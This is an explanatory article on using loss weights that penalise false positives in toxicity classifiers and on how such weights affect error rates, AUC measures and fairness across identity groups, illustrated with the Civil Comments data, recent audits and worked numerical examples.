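# Loss functions that penalise false positives more heavily, and their effect on fairness across identity groups

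## Background: classifiers, false positives and identity groups

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as toxic and civil comments. Developers build one by training a model on labelled examples to reduce a loss function, a formula that scores its errors. The usual loss function penalises equally large errors on harmless and harmful cases equally. A developer who thinks false positives, or harmless cases wrongly flagged as harmful, do more damage than missed harmful cases can increase the penalty for errors on harmless examples, either on all of them or only on those tied to certain groups of people. The method is best known from toxic-comment detection, where harmless comments that mention gay, Black or Muslim people are wrongly flagged more often than other harmless comments.

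### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers give each case a score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the system then picks a threshold, often 0.5, and flags everything that scores above it. Take 1,000 comments of which 80 are toxic, a base rate of 8%, and suppose that a classifier produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (80) | 60 true positives | 20 false negatives |
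| Harmless (920) | 46 false positives | 874 true negatives |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, here 46 of 920, or 5%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic comments that it misses, here 20 of 80, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 60 of 106, or 57%. Even when the FPR is low, nearly half of all flags can be wrong, because harmless comments greatly outnumber toxic ones. Accuracy is not very informative here, because the classifier gets 93.4% of the comments right and a program that never flagged anything would get 92%.

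Precision also depends on the base rate. If the same classifier, with the same FPR and FNR, processes 1,000 comments of which 200 are toxic, it flags 150 toxic and 40 harmless comments, and its precision rises to 79%. Base rates differ between groups, so precision can differ between them even when FPR and FNR are the same.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. At 0.7, the classifier in the example might flag only 18 harmless comments (an FPR of 2%) but catch only 44 toxic ones (an FNR of 45%). In practice, a classifier can perform poorly at any threshold. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested automated detectors on tweets in several languages and found low precision even among the highest-scoring tweets. Lowering the threshold caught more hate speech but added many more false positives. Most of the false positives were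 profane or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score, on average across languages.

To judge the scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the toxic comment scores higher in five of the six toxic–harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Fairness researchers also compute versions of the AUC that compare one group's comments with everyone else's.

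The usual training loss is log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. A harmless comment adds 0.11 to the loss (−ln 0.9) if the model scores it 0.1, and 2.30 (−ln 0.1), about 22 times as much, if the model scores it 0.9. If a model cannot tell the comments in some set apart, it minimises its loss by giving each one a score equal to the share of the set that is toxic. Log loss therefore pushes a model towards calibration, which means that scores match frequencies, so that about 70 of every 100 comments scored 0.7 are toxic.

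A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for one group. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) measured the average gap between scores and actual frequencies for a toxicity classifier trained in the ordinary way. The gap was 0.013 over all comments and 0.096 over comments that mention gay or lesbian people.

### Why identity words raise the score

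Early toxicity classifiers scored civil comments such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything" as abusive. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) documented this problem at Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online discussion, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. Their neural network was trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave the discussion.

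The cause was visible in the word counts. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the held-out sample, then roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, six times the base rate. A model given only the fact that a comment contained this word would minimise its log loss with a score of 0.58, which is already above the usual threshold. A real model also uses the other words, but a short self-description provides little other evidence.

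A neural network can in principle learn that "gay" means one thing in an insult and another in an introduction. Dixon and colleagues argue that theirs did not because the training data contained too few harmless uses of the word for errors on them to add much to the training loss. The imbalance varied by word. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, "homosexual" four times and "muslim" twice, while "black" was only slightly over-represented and "heterosexual" was rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere.

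An experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, presumed harmless, that contained the affected words, and retrained the network. They trained a control version with 4,620 passages picked at random instead. They then tested the networks on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity words into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything", and added up the distances between each word's FPR and the overall FPR. The total fell by 29% with the targeted passages and rose by 5% with the random ones, while AUC on ordinary comments barely changed (0.960 before, 0.959 after). A shortage of harmless examples was clearly part of the problem, but it may not be all of it, since most of the gap remained.

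The problem extended beyond a research prototype to Jigsaw's public classifier, Perspective API. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. It will stay in service until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used it to score machine-written text and found the word "gay" in 4.1% of the texts that scored above 0.5, against 0.7% of all the texts. Some of the high-scoring texts may have been abusive, so the difference alone does not prove error. As a rough check, one member of the team read 50 texts and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear.

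Many platforms and researchers now prompt a large language model to judge a comment instead of training a dedicated classifier. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four such models on sentences that were identical except for the group named, across seven groups. The differences in false positives found in the full test suite largely disappeared. They had come from reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group use for themselves, which the suite contains for only some groups. However, two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In those two models, a heavier penalty on false positives would address the wrong error for women.

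This evidence is not enough to call the older problem solved, because template sentences are short and simple. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) tested two versions of the Perspective classifier on templates and real comments, and found more bias on the real comments.

### The Civil Comments data

Those real comments have since become the standard data for work on the problem. Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform, closed in 2017 and made its archive public (*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, 2023). Jigsaw had about ten people rate each comment, though some comments had more than a hundred raters. A comment's toxicity value is the fraction of raters who called it toxic, and researchers usually count a value of 0.5 or more as toxic. By that rule, about 8% of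 the 1,804,874 comments are toxic.

A subset of the comments also has identity labels. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) reports 405,130 such comments, while Borkan and colleagues give about 450,000. Raters answered questions such as which genders or religions a comment refers to, so the labels cover phrases like "same-sex marriage" as well as the word "gay". Jigsaw chose some of these comments using a model that detects identity content, so the subset is not a random sample of the whole.

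The labels record whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so an identity group here is a group of comments. A Black author's comment about parking belongs to the background, meaning the comments that mention none of the groups under study. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes a version of this data, treats unequal performance across authors, for example on African-American English, as a related but separate problem.

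Toxicity is much more common in comments about some groups than about others. The table gives the toxic share according to Vaidya and colleagues, the share calculated from the comment counts in *WILDS*, and the FPR of models that the *WILDS* team trained to balance their losses on toxic and harmless comments.

| Group mentioned | Toxic share (Vaidya and colleagues) | Toxic share (*WILDS*) | FPR (*WILDS*) |
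|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 19.7% | 31.5% | 27.8% |
| White | 17.8% | 28.2% | 26.6% |
| Gay or lesbian (*WILDS*: all LGBTQ) | 19.0% | 27.5% | 24.0% |
| Muslim | 14.9% | 23.3% | 19.3% |
| Male | 9.6% | 15.4% | 11.6% |
| Female | 9.1% | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| Christian | 5.6% | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Vaidya and colleagues put the toxic share at about 20% for comments that mention Black people, 19% for gay or lesbian people, 15% for Muslims and 6% for Christians, but the shares from the *WILDS* counts are at least 1.5 times as high. Borkan and colleagues, who created the data set, report shares in line with the higher figures: 28.4% for comments about gay people, 15.0% for men and 13.7% for women. They count almost the same number of comments mentioning gay people (10,997) as Vaidya and colleagues (11,060), so the two teams probably differed in which comments they counted as toxic, although Vaidya and colleagues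 report the usual cutoff of 0.5. The higher shares look more trustworthy, but the ranking of the groups is nearly the same in both sets.

The FPR in the table closely follows the toxic share. The models wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless comments that mention Black people and about one in fourteen of those that mention Christians. Harmless comments about white people were wrongly flagged almost as often as those about Black people. This makes sense if the errors come from an association between the word and abuse, which would depend on how often a group comes up in toxic comments, whether or not it is a minority. However, *WILDS* cautions that comments about some groups may be intrinsically harder to judge, with more disagreement among the raters, and that this could account for part of the differences.

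A recent classifier that Surana trained on 160,000 of these comments shows the same pattern. It made errors on 5.35% of test comments overall. Its error rate was higher than on the background by 19.9 percentage points for comments mentioning white people, 16.5 points for those mentioning gay or lesbian people, and 3.8 points for those mentioning Christians. These figures include both false positives and false negatives.

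### One weight for all, or extra weight for some

Dixon and colleagues corrected their training data by adding harmless text containing the affected identity terms. The problem arose because harmless comments with these terms are scarce, and collecting more can be expensive. Adding a weight to the loss function has a similar effect and uses only existing examples. Multiplying the loss on a harmless comment by three gives it the same influence on training as three identical copies.

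The simplest version applies one false-positive weight, w, to every harmless example. Scores then tend to fall for all comments, and fewer harmless ones cross the threshold. But the identity word remains as strong a sign of toxicity as before, relative to other words. In the Wikipedia data, the odds of toxicity, meaning toxic comments per harmless one, were about 1.36 for comments containing "gay" and 0.11 for comments in general. Setting w = 3 divides both by three, to about 0.45 and 0.035, so the odds for comments containing the word are still about 13 times the general odds.

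The alternative is a group weight, which raises the loss only on harmless examples that mention particular groups. Vaidya and colleagues tripled the loss for harmless comments that mention an identity. Applying a weight of three to "gay" in the Wikipedia figures lowers the odds for that word to 0.45 and barely changes the general odds, so the ratio drops from about 13 to about 4. In most fairness research, "penalising false positives" refers to this version. The hazard is that abusive comments also contain the word, so their scores may fall along with those of the harmless ones.

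The same problem arises when a program flags people and a wrong flag harms them. A city might investigate an honest welfare applicant, as in Amsterdam's screening system, a bank might turn down a reliable borrower, or a medical test might send a healthy patient for needless treatment. In these settings, the identity group consists of the people being classified, rather than texts that mention them. The relative harm of false positives and false negatives can also be quite different, since a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm.

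## Measuring which groups are wrongly flagged

Before weighting the loss, a developer needs to know which groups the current classifier flags too often or too rarely, and by how much. There are several ways to measure this, and some can miss a disparity that is obvious in others.

### Error rates at a threshold

The most direct method is to fix the threshold at which the system will run, then compute the FPR and FNR separately for the comments that mention each group. In the *WILDS* results above, the FPR was 27.8% for comments that mention Black people and 7.4% for those that mention Christians. The difference is 20.4 percentage points and the ratio is 3.8.

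These two summaries can move in opposite directions. If a higher threshold cut the rates to 5% and 1%, the difference would shrink to 4 points while the ratio would grow to 5. The difference gives the number of extra wrong flags per 100 harmless comments, so it is closer to the total harm. The ratio shows how unevenly the harm falls, but it becomes unstable when the lower rate is near zero. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. In the *WILDS* data, harmless comments about Black people go unflagged 0.78 times as often as those about Christians, which makes the disparity seem much smaller than the ratio of 3.8 for wrong flags. It is safest to report both rates.

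The FPR is not enough on its own, because a classifier that never flags a group's comments has an FPR of zero for that group. Equalised odds therefore requires both the FPR and the FNR to be the same in every group. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020) point out in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* that equal overall error rates are a weaker requirement and can hide a serious imbalance. Suppose two groups each have 80 harmless and 20 toxic comments. In the first group, the classifier wrongly flags eight harmless comments and misses two toxic ones. In the second, it wrongly flags two and misses eight. Both groups have an error rate of 10%, but the first has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 10%, while the second has an FPR of 2.5% and an FNR of 40%. Equalised odds does not require precision or calibration to be equal across groups.

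With dozens of identity words, a table of error rates becomes hard to read. Dixon and colleagues condensed theirs into two sums, the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED):

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|  and  FNED = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

Here FPRₜ is the rate for sentences that contain the word t, and FPR is the rate for the whole test set. If the overall FPR is 10% and three words have rates of 25%, 8% and 9%, the FPED is 15 + 2 + 1 = 18 points. Rates of 16%, 4% and 4% also give 18 points, although the largest gap is only 6 points instead of 15. The sum also grows with the length of the word list, so FPEDs are comparable only between models tested on the same list. Dixon and colleagues set each model's threshold at the point where its FPR and FNR were equal on ordinary comments, but a platform might choose a different threshold.

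### Measures that need no threshold

The AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but computing it separately for each group's comments can hide bias against one group. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave much higher scores to all comments containing the word "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". The AUC was 0.93 within each of the three groups, because toxic comments mostly outscored harmless ones from the same group. Across all the comments, the AUC was 0.79, because harmless "short" comments outscored many toxic comments from the other groups.

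Borkan and colleagues solved this by pairing a group's comments with the background. They compute three AUCs for each group:

- **Subgroup AUC** is the chance that a toxic comment mentioning the group scores above a harmless comment that also mentions it. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell the two apart.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a toxic background comment scores above a harmless comment mentioning the group. A low value points to false positives against the group.
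- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a toxic comment mentioning the group scores above a harmless background comment. A low value points to missed abuse.

None of the three depends on the group's base rate, which is useful when base rates differ as much as they do in Civil Comments. Borkan and colleagues add a measure called the average equality gap. For harmless comments, it is the probability that a comment mentioning the group scores higher than a background comment, minus 0.5. Zero means no overall shift, and 0.5 means the group's harmless comments always score higher. The table shows how the measures respond to some of the score patterns Borkan and colleagues simulated.

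| Simulated pattern in the group's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Average equality gap, harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| Much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.50 |
| Toxic and harmless scores overlap | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| More spread out, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

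When one group's scores are slightly too high, the three AUCs are almost perfect, because some threshold still separates toxic from harmless comments in both groups. But if the platform picks a slightly lower threshold, the only harmless comments that cross it will be that group's. No measure in the table detects the last pattern.

The measures also gave conflicting results on real classifiers. Borkan and colleagues compared the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model, using the template sentences of Dixon and colleagues. In the first version, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word was more likely than not to score higher than a toxic sentence about someone else. Jigsaw then added harmless training text with the affected words, and by the sixth version the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". But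 the average equality gap for harmless "gay" sentences barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47. The new training data had moved these sentences below most of the toxic ones, but about 97% of the time they still scored above a harmless sentence about another group.

### Combining the groups into one score

In 2019 Jigsaw used the three AUCs to score a public competition on the Civil Comments data. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to its slides for Data Council, a data-engineering conference. The rules had to turn 27 group figures, three for each of nine groups, into one number without letting good results for some groups cancel out bad results for others. The scoring code survives in mlebench, a collection of past competitions that OpenAI repackaged to test AI systems. It combines the nine values of each AUC with a power mean, using the exponent p = −5:

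M = ((m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) / 9)^(−1/5)

The final score is the average of the three power means and the overall AUC, each counting for a quarter.

A power mean with a negative exponent gives low values more influence, so a team gains most by improving its worst group. Suppose eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.70. The ordinary mean is 0.922 and the power mean is 0.888. Raising the worst group to 0.75 adds 0.020 to the power mean, while raising one of the others to 1.00 adds only 0.003. Either change would add the same amount to the ordinary mean.

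The effect is weaker when groups differ less. Surana's baseline classifier had BPSN AUCs between 0.764 and 0.912 for eight groups. Their ordinary mean is 0.834 and their power mean with p = −5 is 0.826, well above the worst value. The worst-off group's own AUC is therefore useful alongside the combined score.

### When the ranking improves but the decisions do not

An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can improve while the false positive rate (FPR) at a fixed threshold stays the same. Suppose four toxic background comments score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and five harmless comments mentioning a group score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.75 and 0.85. The toxic comment scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. If retraining lowers the two highest harmless scores to 0.55, the BPSN AUC rises to 1.0. But at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier still flags both comments, so the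 FPR stays at 40%.

Equal AUCs do not guarantee equal error rates. Vogel and colleagues constructed an example in which a bank approves loan applicants who score above a cutoff. Applicants who would default have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Among applicants who would repay, those in one group mostly score above 0.8, with a few very low scores, while those in the other are spread between about 0.6 and 1. The AUCs are identical because averaging over all thresholds cancels the differences, but at a strict cutoff the bank approves very different shares of the applicants who would repay. Borkan and colleagues proved a similar limit for their own measure, the average equality gap. A gap of zero guarantees that the groups' rates match at some threshold between 0 and 1, but that may not be the threshold in use.

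A group's BPSN AUC can improve while the gap between its error rate and the background rate widens at a fixed threshold. When Surana gave more weight to examples from rare groups, the BPSN AUC for comments mentioning white people rose from 0.780 to 0.884, but the gap between their error rate and the background rate at a threshold of 0.5 grew from 19.9 to 21.7 percentage points.

Threshold measures have the opposite weakness, since a gap between groups at 0.5 may vanish or reverse at 0.7. A developer who has not yet chosen a threshold, or who supplies scores to many platforms, needs the AUCs. Someone running a system needs the FPR and FNR at the threshold in use, and preferably at a few thresholds on either side.

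### Small groups give uncertain rates

Even a large test set can contain few comments about a particular group. Surana's has 20,000 comments, of which 83 mention Jewish people. If about a tenth of those are toxic, some 75 harmless ones remain for measuring the FPR. When the true rate is 5%, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 75) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

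If a classifier's true false positive rate (FPR) for a group is 5%, it would wrongly flag between three and four of 75 harmless comments on average. By chance alone, about one test set in five would contain either at most one wrong flag (a measured FPR of 1.3% or less) or at least seven (9.3% or more). The difference between the measured rates of two such groups has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Reducing the standard error of a single group's rate to half a point would take 1,900 harmless comments.

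Missed abuse is even harder to measure, because toxic comments are rarer. If a group has eight toxic comments, each miss raises the FNR by 12.5 percentage points. Surana leaves out the BNSP AUC for comments about Black, Muslim, Jewish, and gay or lesbian people because the test set has too few toxic comments about them. A developer would be likely to add weight for these groups, but the test set cannot show whether the weights make the model miss more abuse against them.

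Noise also inflates the summed gaps (the FPED), because the gaps are absolute values and errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If nine groups each had 75 harmless comments and a true FPR of 5%, the FPED would still average about 18 percentage points. A fall in the FPED after weighting could therefore be partly due to chance.

Bootstrap intervals show how uncertain the measure is. The developer draws a new test set of the same size from the original, at random and with replacement, so some comments appear more than once and others not at all. The developer computes the measure on this set, repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times, as Surana did, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models, the developer scores both on the same redrawn comments, which removes the variation that affects both equally.

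However, the bootstrap only redraws comments already in the test set. If the classifier flags none of 75 harmless comments, every redrawn set also has an FPR of zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Yet a classifier with a true FPR of 3.9% would flag none of 75 harmless comments about one time in twenty.

### Identity-swapped templates

Templates get around the shortage of comments by giving every group the same number of test sentences with the same wording. They also avoid a problem with real data, where comments about one group may be angrier or harder to judge than comments about another.

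Wang and Song audited language models this way. They used HateCheck, a published suite of short test sentences, and kept the 421 templates that exist for all seven of its groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless. For each template, they subtracted the average error on the other six groups from the error on the group in question, then averaged the differences across templates. This "excess error" isolates the effect of the group's name. They resampled whole templates in the bootstrap because errors on seven versions of one sentence are not independent.

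Templates cover only the identity words on a hand-written list, and Borkan and colleagues conclude that templates are best at revealing large disparities tied to specific words. Error rates on templates also don't predict error rates on a platform, where other kinds of sentences are common.

Some language cannot be tested by swapping one group's name for another's. Wang and Song had to exclude 132 templates that exist for only some groups, including 81 with reclaimed slurs and 30 with words that only look or sound like slurs. A controlled comparison therefore leaves out wrong flags on such language, even though a platform's users would notice them.

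### How large the gaps are in 2026

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (September 2026), Becker, Jongen and colleagues reported a disparity after repeating HateBench, a test of hate speech detectors on text that language models wrote about 34 identity groups. The nine detectors included Perspective and two versions of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. The researchers set each detector's threshold to maximise F1, a combined measure of precision and the share of hate caught.

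In the "gay" category, Perspective correctly flagged 87 samples and wrongly flagged 508, a precision of 15%, compared with 77% over the whole data set. In one wrongly flagged sample, the speaker said they were glad to be gay. Every other detector except BERT-HateXplain also did badly in this category, including both Detoxify models, although the paper gives no counts for those two. Over the whole data set, the Detoxify models had a precision of 72% and 73% and missed 9% and 8% of the hate.

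These figures are poor evidence of how large the disparity is. Perspective's 595 flags exceed the number of samples the category should contain. The original data set has 7,838 samples, or about 230 per group, and the regenerated one has 314 about gay people. Nobody can compute an FPR without a reliable count of harmless samples. The problem also did not appear in the original study's results, and Becker and colleagues blame their thresholds. That explanation is not very convincing for Perspective, whose overall F1 was almost the same in both studies (0.819 and 0.821). A mistake in sorting or counting the samples seems at least as likely.

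Labels that are less accurate for some groups can make a detector appear biased even if it treats all groups alike. In the same study, Becker and colleagues used a language model to label their regenerated samples, after checking it against the human labels in the original set. In that check, the model's F1 was 0.96 for samples about Christians but only 0.76 for those about Black people and 0.75 for those about Asian people.

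Wang and Song's November audit gives clearer evidence. They tested four language models from Chinese developers, each with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%. The table shows how much more often each model missed hateful sentences about two of the groups than the same sentences about the other six, in percentage points with 95% bootstrap intervals.

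| Model | Extra misses, women | Extra misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 often described hostility towards "women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people an attack on a group. When HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, was added, Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change within the margin of error. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

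The evidence of extra false positives was much weaker. On the full test suite, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of these 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. On identical templates, the excess fell to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. That interval only just excludes zero, and one or two of the 28 such comparisons (four models by seven groups) would be expected to exclude zero by chance. A developer would need more harmless sentences about Black people, including real ones, before deciding whether GLM has a bias that weighting should correct.

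## Turning the cost of a false positive into a loss weight

With enough data and a flexible enough model, giving every harmless example the same false-positive weight, w, changes decisions in the same way as raising the threshold to a value that can be calculated from w. A higher threshold affects groups differently, so using one weight for everyone can make the groups less equal by some measures.

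### From a weight to a threshold

Suppose that the model cannot tell the comments in some set apart, and that a share h of them are toxic. If the model gives them all the score q, their average weighted log loss is

L(q) = −h ln q − w(1 − h) ln(1 − q)

The first term comes from the toxic comments and the second from the harmless ones. Raising q shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The loss is lowest where these effects cancel, so that the slope of L is zero:

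−h/q + w(1 − h)/(1 − q) = 0

Multiplying out gives h(1 − q) = w(1 − h)q, and solving for q gives

q = h / (h + w(1 − h))

The slope always increases with q, so there is no other minimum. With w = 1 the formula reduces to q = h, the calibrated score. With w = 3, comments that are 60% likely to be toxic get a score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 3 × 0.4) = 0.33.

The same result is simpler in terms of odds:

q / (1 − q) = (1/w) × h / (1 − h)

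The weight divides every comment's odds of toxicity by w. A classifier that flags scores above 0.5 flags comments whose weighted odds exceed 1, so their true odds must exceed w. In terms of probability, this means

h > w / (1 + w)

| Weight on harmless examples (w) | Flags comments with h above | Score of a comment with h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
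| 3 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

Since all the odds shrink by the same factor, the comments stay in the same order. In this ideal case, a uniform weight does not change the BPSN AUC or any other measure of ranking.

The threshold can also be found without solving for q. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem by Scott for convex losses, under which the threshold depends only on the slopes of the two losses at a score of 0.5. With respect to the log-odds, the slope there is −1/2 for a toxic comment and w/2 for a harmless one. The threshold t is the probability at which they balance, so t × 1/2 = (1 − t) × w/2, which again gives t = w / (1 + w).

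### Setting the weight from stated harms

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, started from the cost of each possible outcome:

| | Truly harmless | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | c₀₀ | c₀₁ |
| Flagged | c₁₀ | c₁₁ |

Flagging a case that is harmful with probability h costs (1 − h)c₁₀ + hc₁₁ on average, and leaving it alone costs (1 − h)c₀₀ + hc₀₁. Flagging is cheaper when h is above

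(c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁)

Setting this equal to w / (1 + w) gives the weight:

w = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₀₁ − c₁₁)

The weight is therefore the extra harm of flagging a harmless case, divided by the extra harm of missing a harmful one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the weight is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. Ling and Sheng (2008) use this form in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) apply the same rule to fair classification in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, and note that only relative costs affect the decisions, so the unit of cost does not matter.

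Suppose a platform judges that removing a civil comment does 6 units of harm and leaving up a toxic one does 2. If correct decisions do no harm, w = 6 / 2 = 3. If removing a toxic comment also does 0.5 units of harm, because its author may appeal, then w = 6 / (2 − 0.5) = 4, and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.8.

It's easy to get the costs wrong by measuring them from different starting points. Elkan's example is a German loan data set published with a cost of 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, 5 for lending to someone who defaults, and 0 for a correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. The published table counts the lost profit as a cost of refusing instead of a gain from lending. This mistake distorts the bank's total costs but not the threshold, which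 depends only on the difference in cost between refusing and lending to the same type of applicant. Counting the same harm twice does change the threshold. If a platform enters −1 as the cost of publishing a civil comment and +1 as the cost of removing it, when both stand for the same lost speech, w is twice as high as it should be.

The harm of a false positive also depends on what a flag does. If a flag puts a comment in a moderator's queue, a mistake takes a few minutes of work and causes some delay, so a platform might reasonably choose a weight below 1. Automatic deletion silences the author, and might call for a weight of 9 or more. A platform that finds units of harm too abstract can start from how sure it wants to be before it deletes a comment. Requiring 90% certainty corresponds to w = 9.

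These figures assume that the system flags scores above 0.5. Elkan proved a more general rule for a system that flags scores above some other value, p₀. To make it flag only cases with h above p*, the weight on harmless examples should be

w = p* / (1 − p*) × (1 − p₀) / p₀

If a platform already flags scores above 0.7 and wants to be 90% sure a comment is toxic before flagging it, the right weight is w = 9 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 3.9. With w = 9, it would flag only comments more than 95% likely to be toxic.

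Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, argue that the costs should come from experts in the field where the classifier will be used, and that developers should not tune them like a learning rate. This is good advice for a fairness project, because if a developer tries many weights and keeps the one with the best fairness score, that weight no longer reflects anyone's view of the harms. But the costs are often uncertain. One response, described in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, is to train on the expected cost averaged over a range of plausible costs. For some ranges, the result is ordinary log loss.

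Weights that balance the classes have a different purpose, and they can lower the threshold for flagging a comment, which increases false positives. If 8% of comments are toxic, giving the toxic and harmless comments equal total weight means setting w to 0.08/0.92, or 0.087. The classifier then flags any comment that is more than 8% likely to be toxic. *WILDS* balanced its losses this way, which helps explain the high FPRs of its models.

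### One weight, two groups

This example uses 1,000 comments that mention an identity and 1,000 background comments. An unweighted model gives each comment one of four calibrated scores. The last two columns show how many comments received each score, then how many of those are toxic and how many are harmless.

| Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 3 | Identity mentioned | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
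| 0.02 | 0.007 | 600 (12 toxic, 588 harmless) | 900 (18 toxic, 882 harmless) |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 150 (60 toxic, 90 harmless) | 40 (16 toxic, 24 harmless) |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 150 (90 toxic, 60 harmless) | 50 (30 toxic, 20 harmless) |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 100 (90 toxic, 10 harmless) | 10 (9 toxic, 1 harmless) |

With no extra weight, the classifier flags the comments scored 0.6 and 0.9. With w = 3, only those that originally scored 0.9 stay above 0.5.

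| | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, identity mentioned | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| FPR, background | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Difference in FPR | 7.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Ratio of FPRs | 4 | 12 |
| FNR, identity mentioned | 29% | 64% |
| FNR, background | 47% | 88% |
| Precision, identity mentioned | 72% | 90% |
| Precision, background | 65% | 90% |
| Accuracy, both groups | 90.2% | 88.2% |

The weight removes 80 false positives and adds 120 missed toxic comments, so accuracy falls by two percentage points. By the platform's own standard, which treats a false positive as three times as harmful as a miss, total harm still falls from 379 units to 259. Comments that mention the identity account for 60 of the 80 false positives removed and 90 of the 120 misses added. If those misses are attacks on the group, its members can speak about themselves more freely but are less protected from abuse.

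Whether the groups are now treated more equally depends on the measure. The difference in FPR shrinks by more than four-fifths, but the ratio triples. A harmless comment that mentions the identity was four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless background comment, and is now twelve times as likely. Precision becomes identical for the two groups. The difference in FNR grows from 18 to 23 percentage points, so the classifier is still far from equalised odds. The BPSN AUC stays at 0.79 (counting ties as half) because the comments are still ranked in the same order.

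The smaller difference in FPR means less harm, but the larger ratio shows that the bias remains. The weight has made wrongful flags rare for everyone without making the classifier better at recognising harmless comments about the identity.

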